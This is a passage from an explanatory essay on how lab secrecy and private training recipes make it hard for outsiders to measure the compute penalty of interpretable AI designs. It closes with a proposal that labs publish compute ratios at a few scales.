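A public series can only use public baselines, and the best ones may be private. Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. If an interpretable design had a 2× penalty against DeepSeek's recipe, its penalty against Magic's would be about 100×, unless it could adopt the same improvements. Outsiders can't tell how much of such a lead an interpretable design could adopt, because they don't know whether it comes from data, which any design could use, or from an architecture that conflicts with the interpretability constraint.

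Developers have commercial reasons to withhold this information. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and Kaplan says that laboratories rarely share such data. Even when a company gives outsiders access, they may not be able to report what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

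Secrecy can also change the penalty itself. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that if leading companies keep their innovations from spreading, progress could slow substantially for everyone else. Academic groups and small companies, which do much of the work on interpretable designs, would then fall further behind the private frontier while the public series showed a stable penalty.

A laboratory could measure the penalty using its own best training recipe and publish only the compute ratio at a few scales. This would reveal far less than publishing a loss curve, and an outside evaluator could check that the laboratory had tuned both designs equally well.
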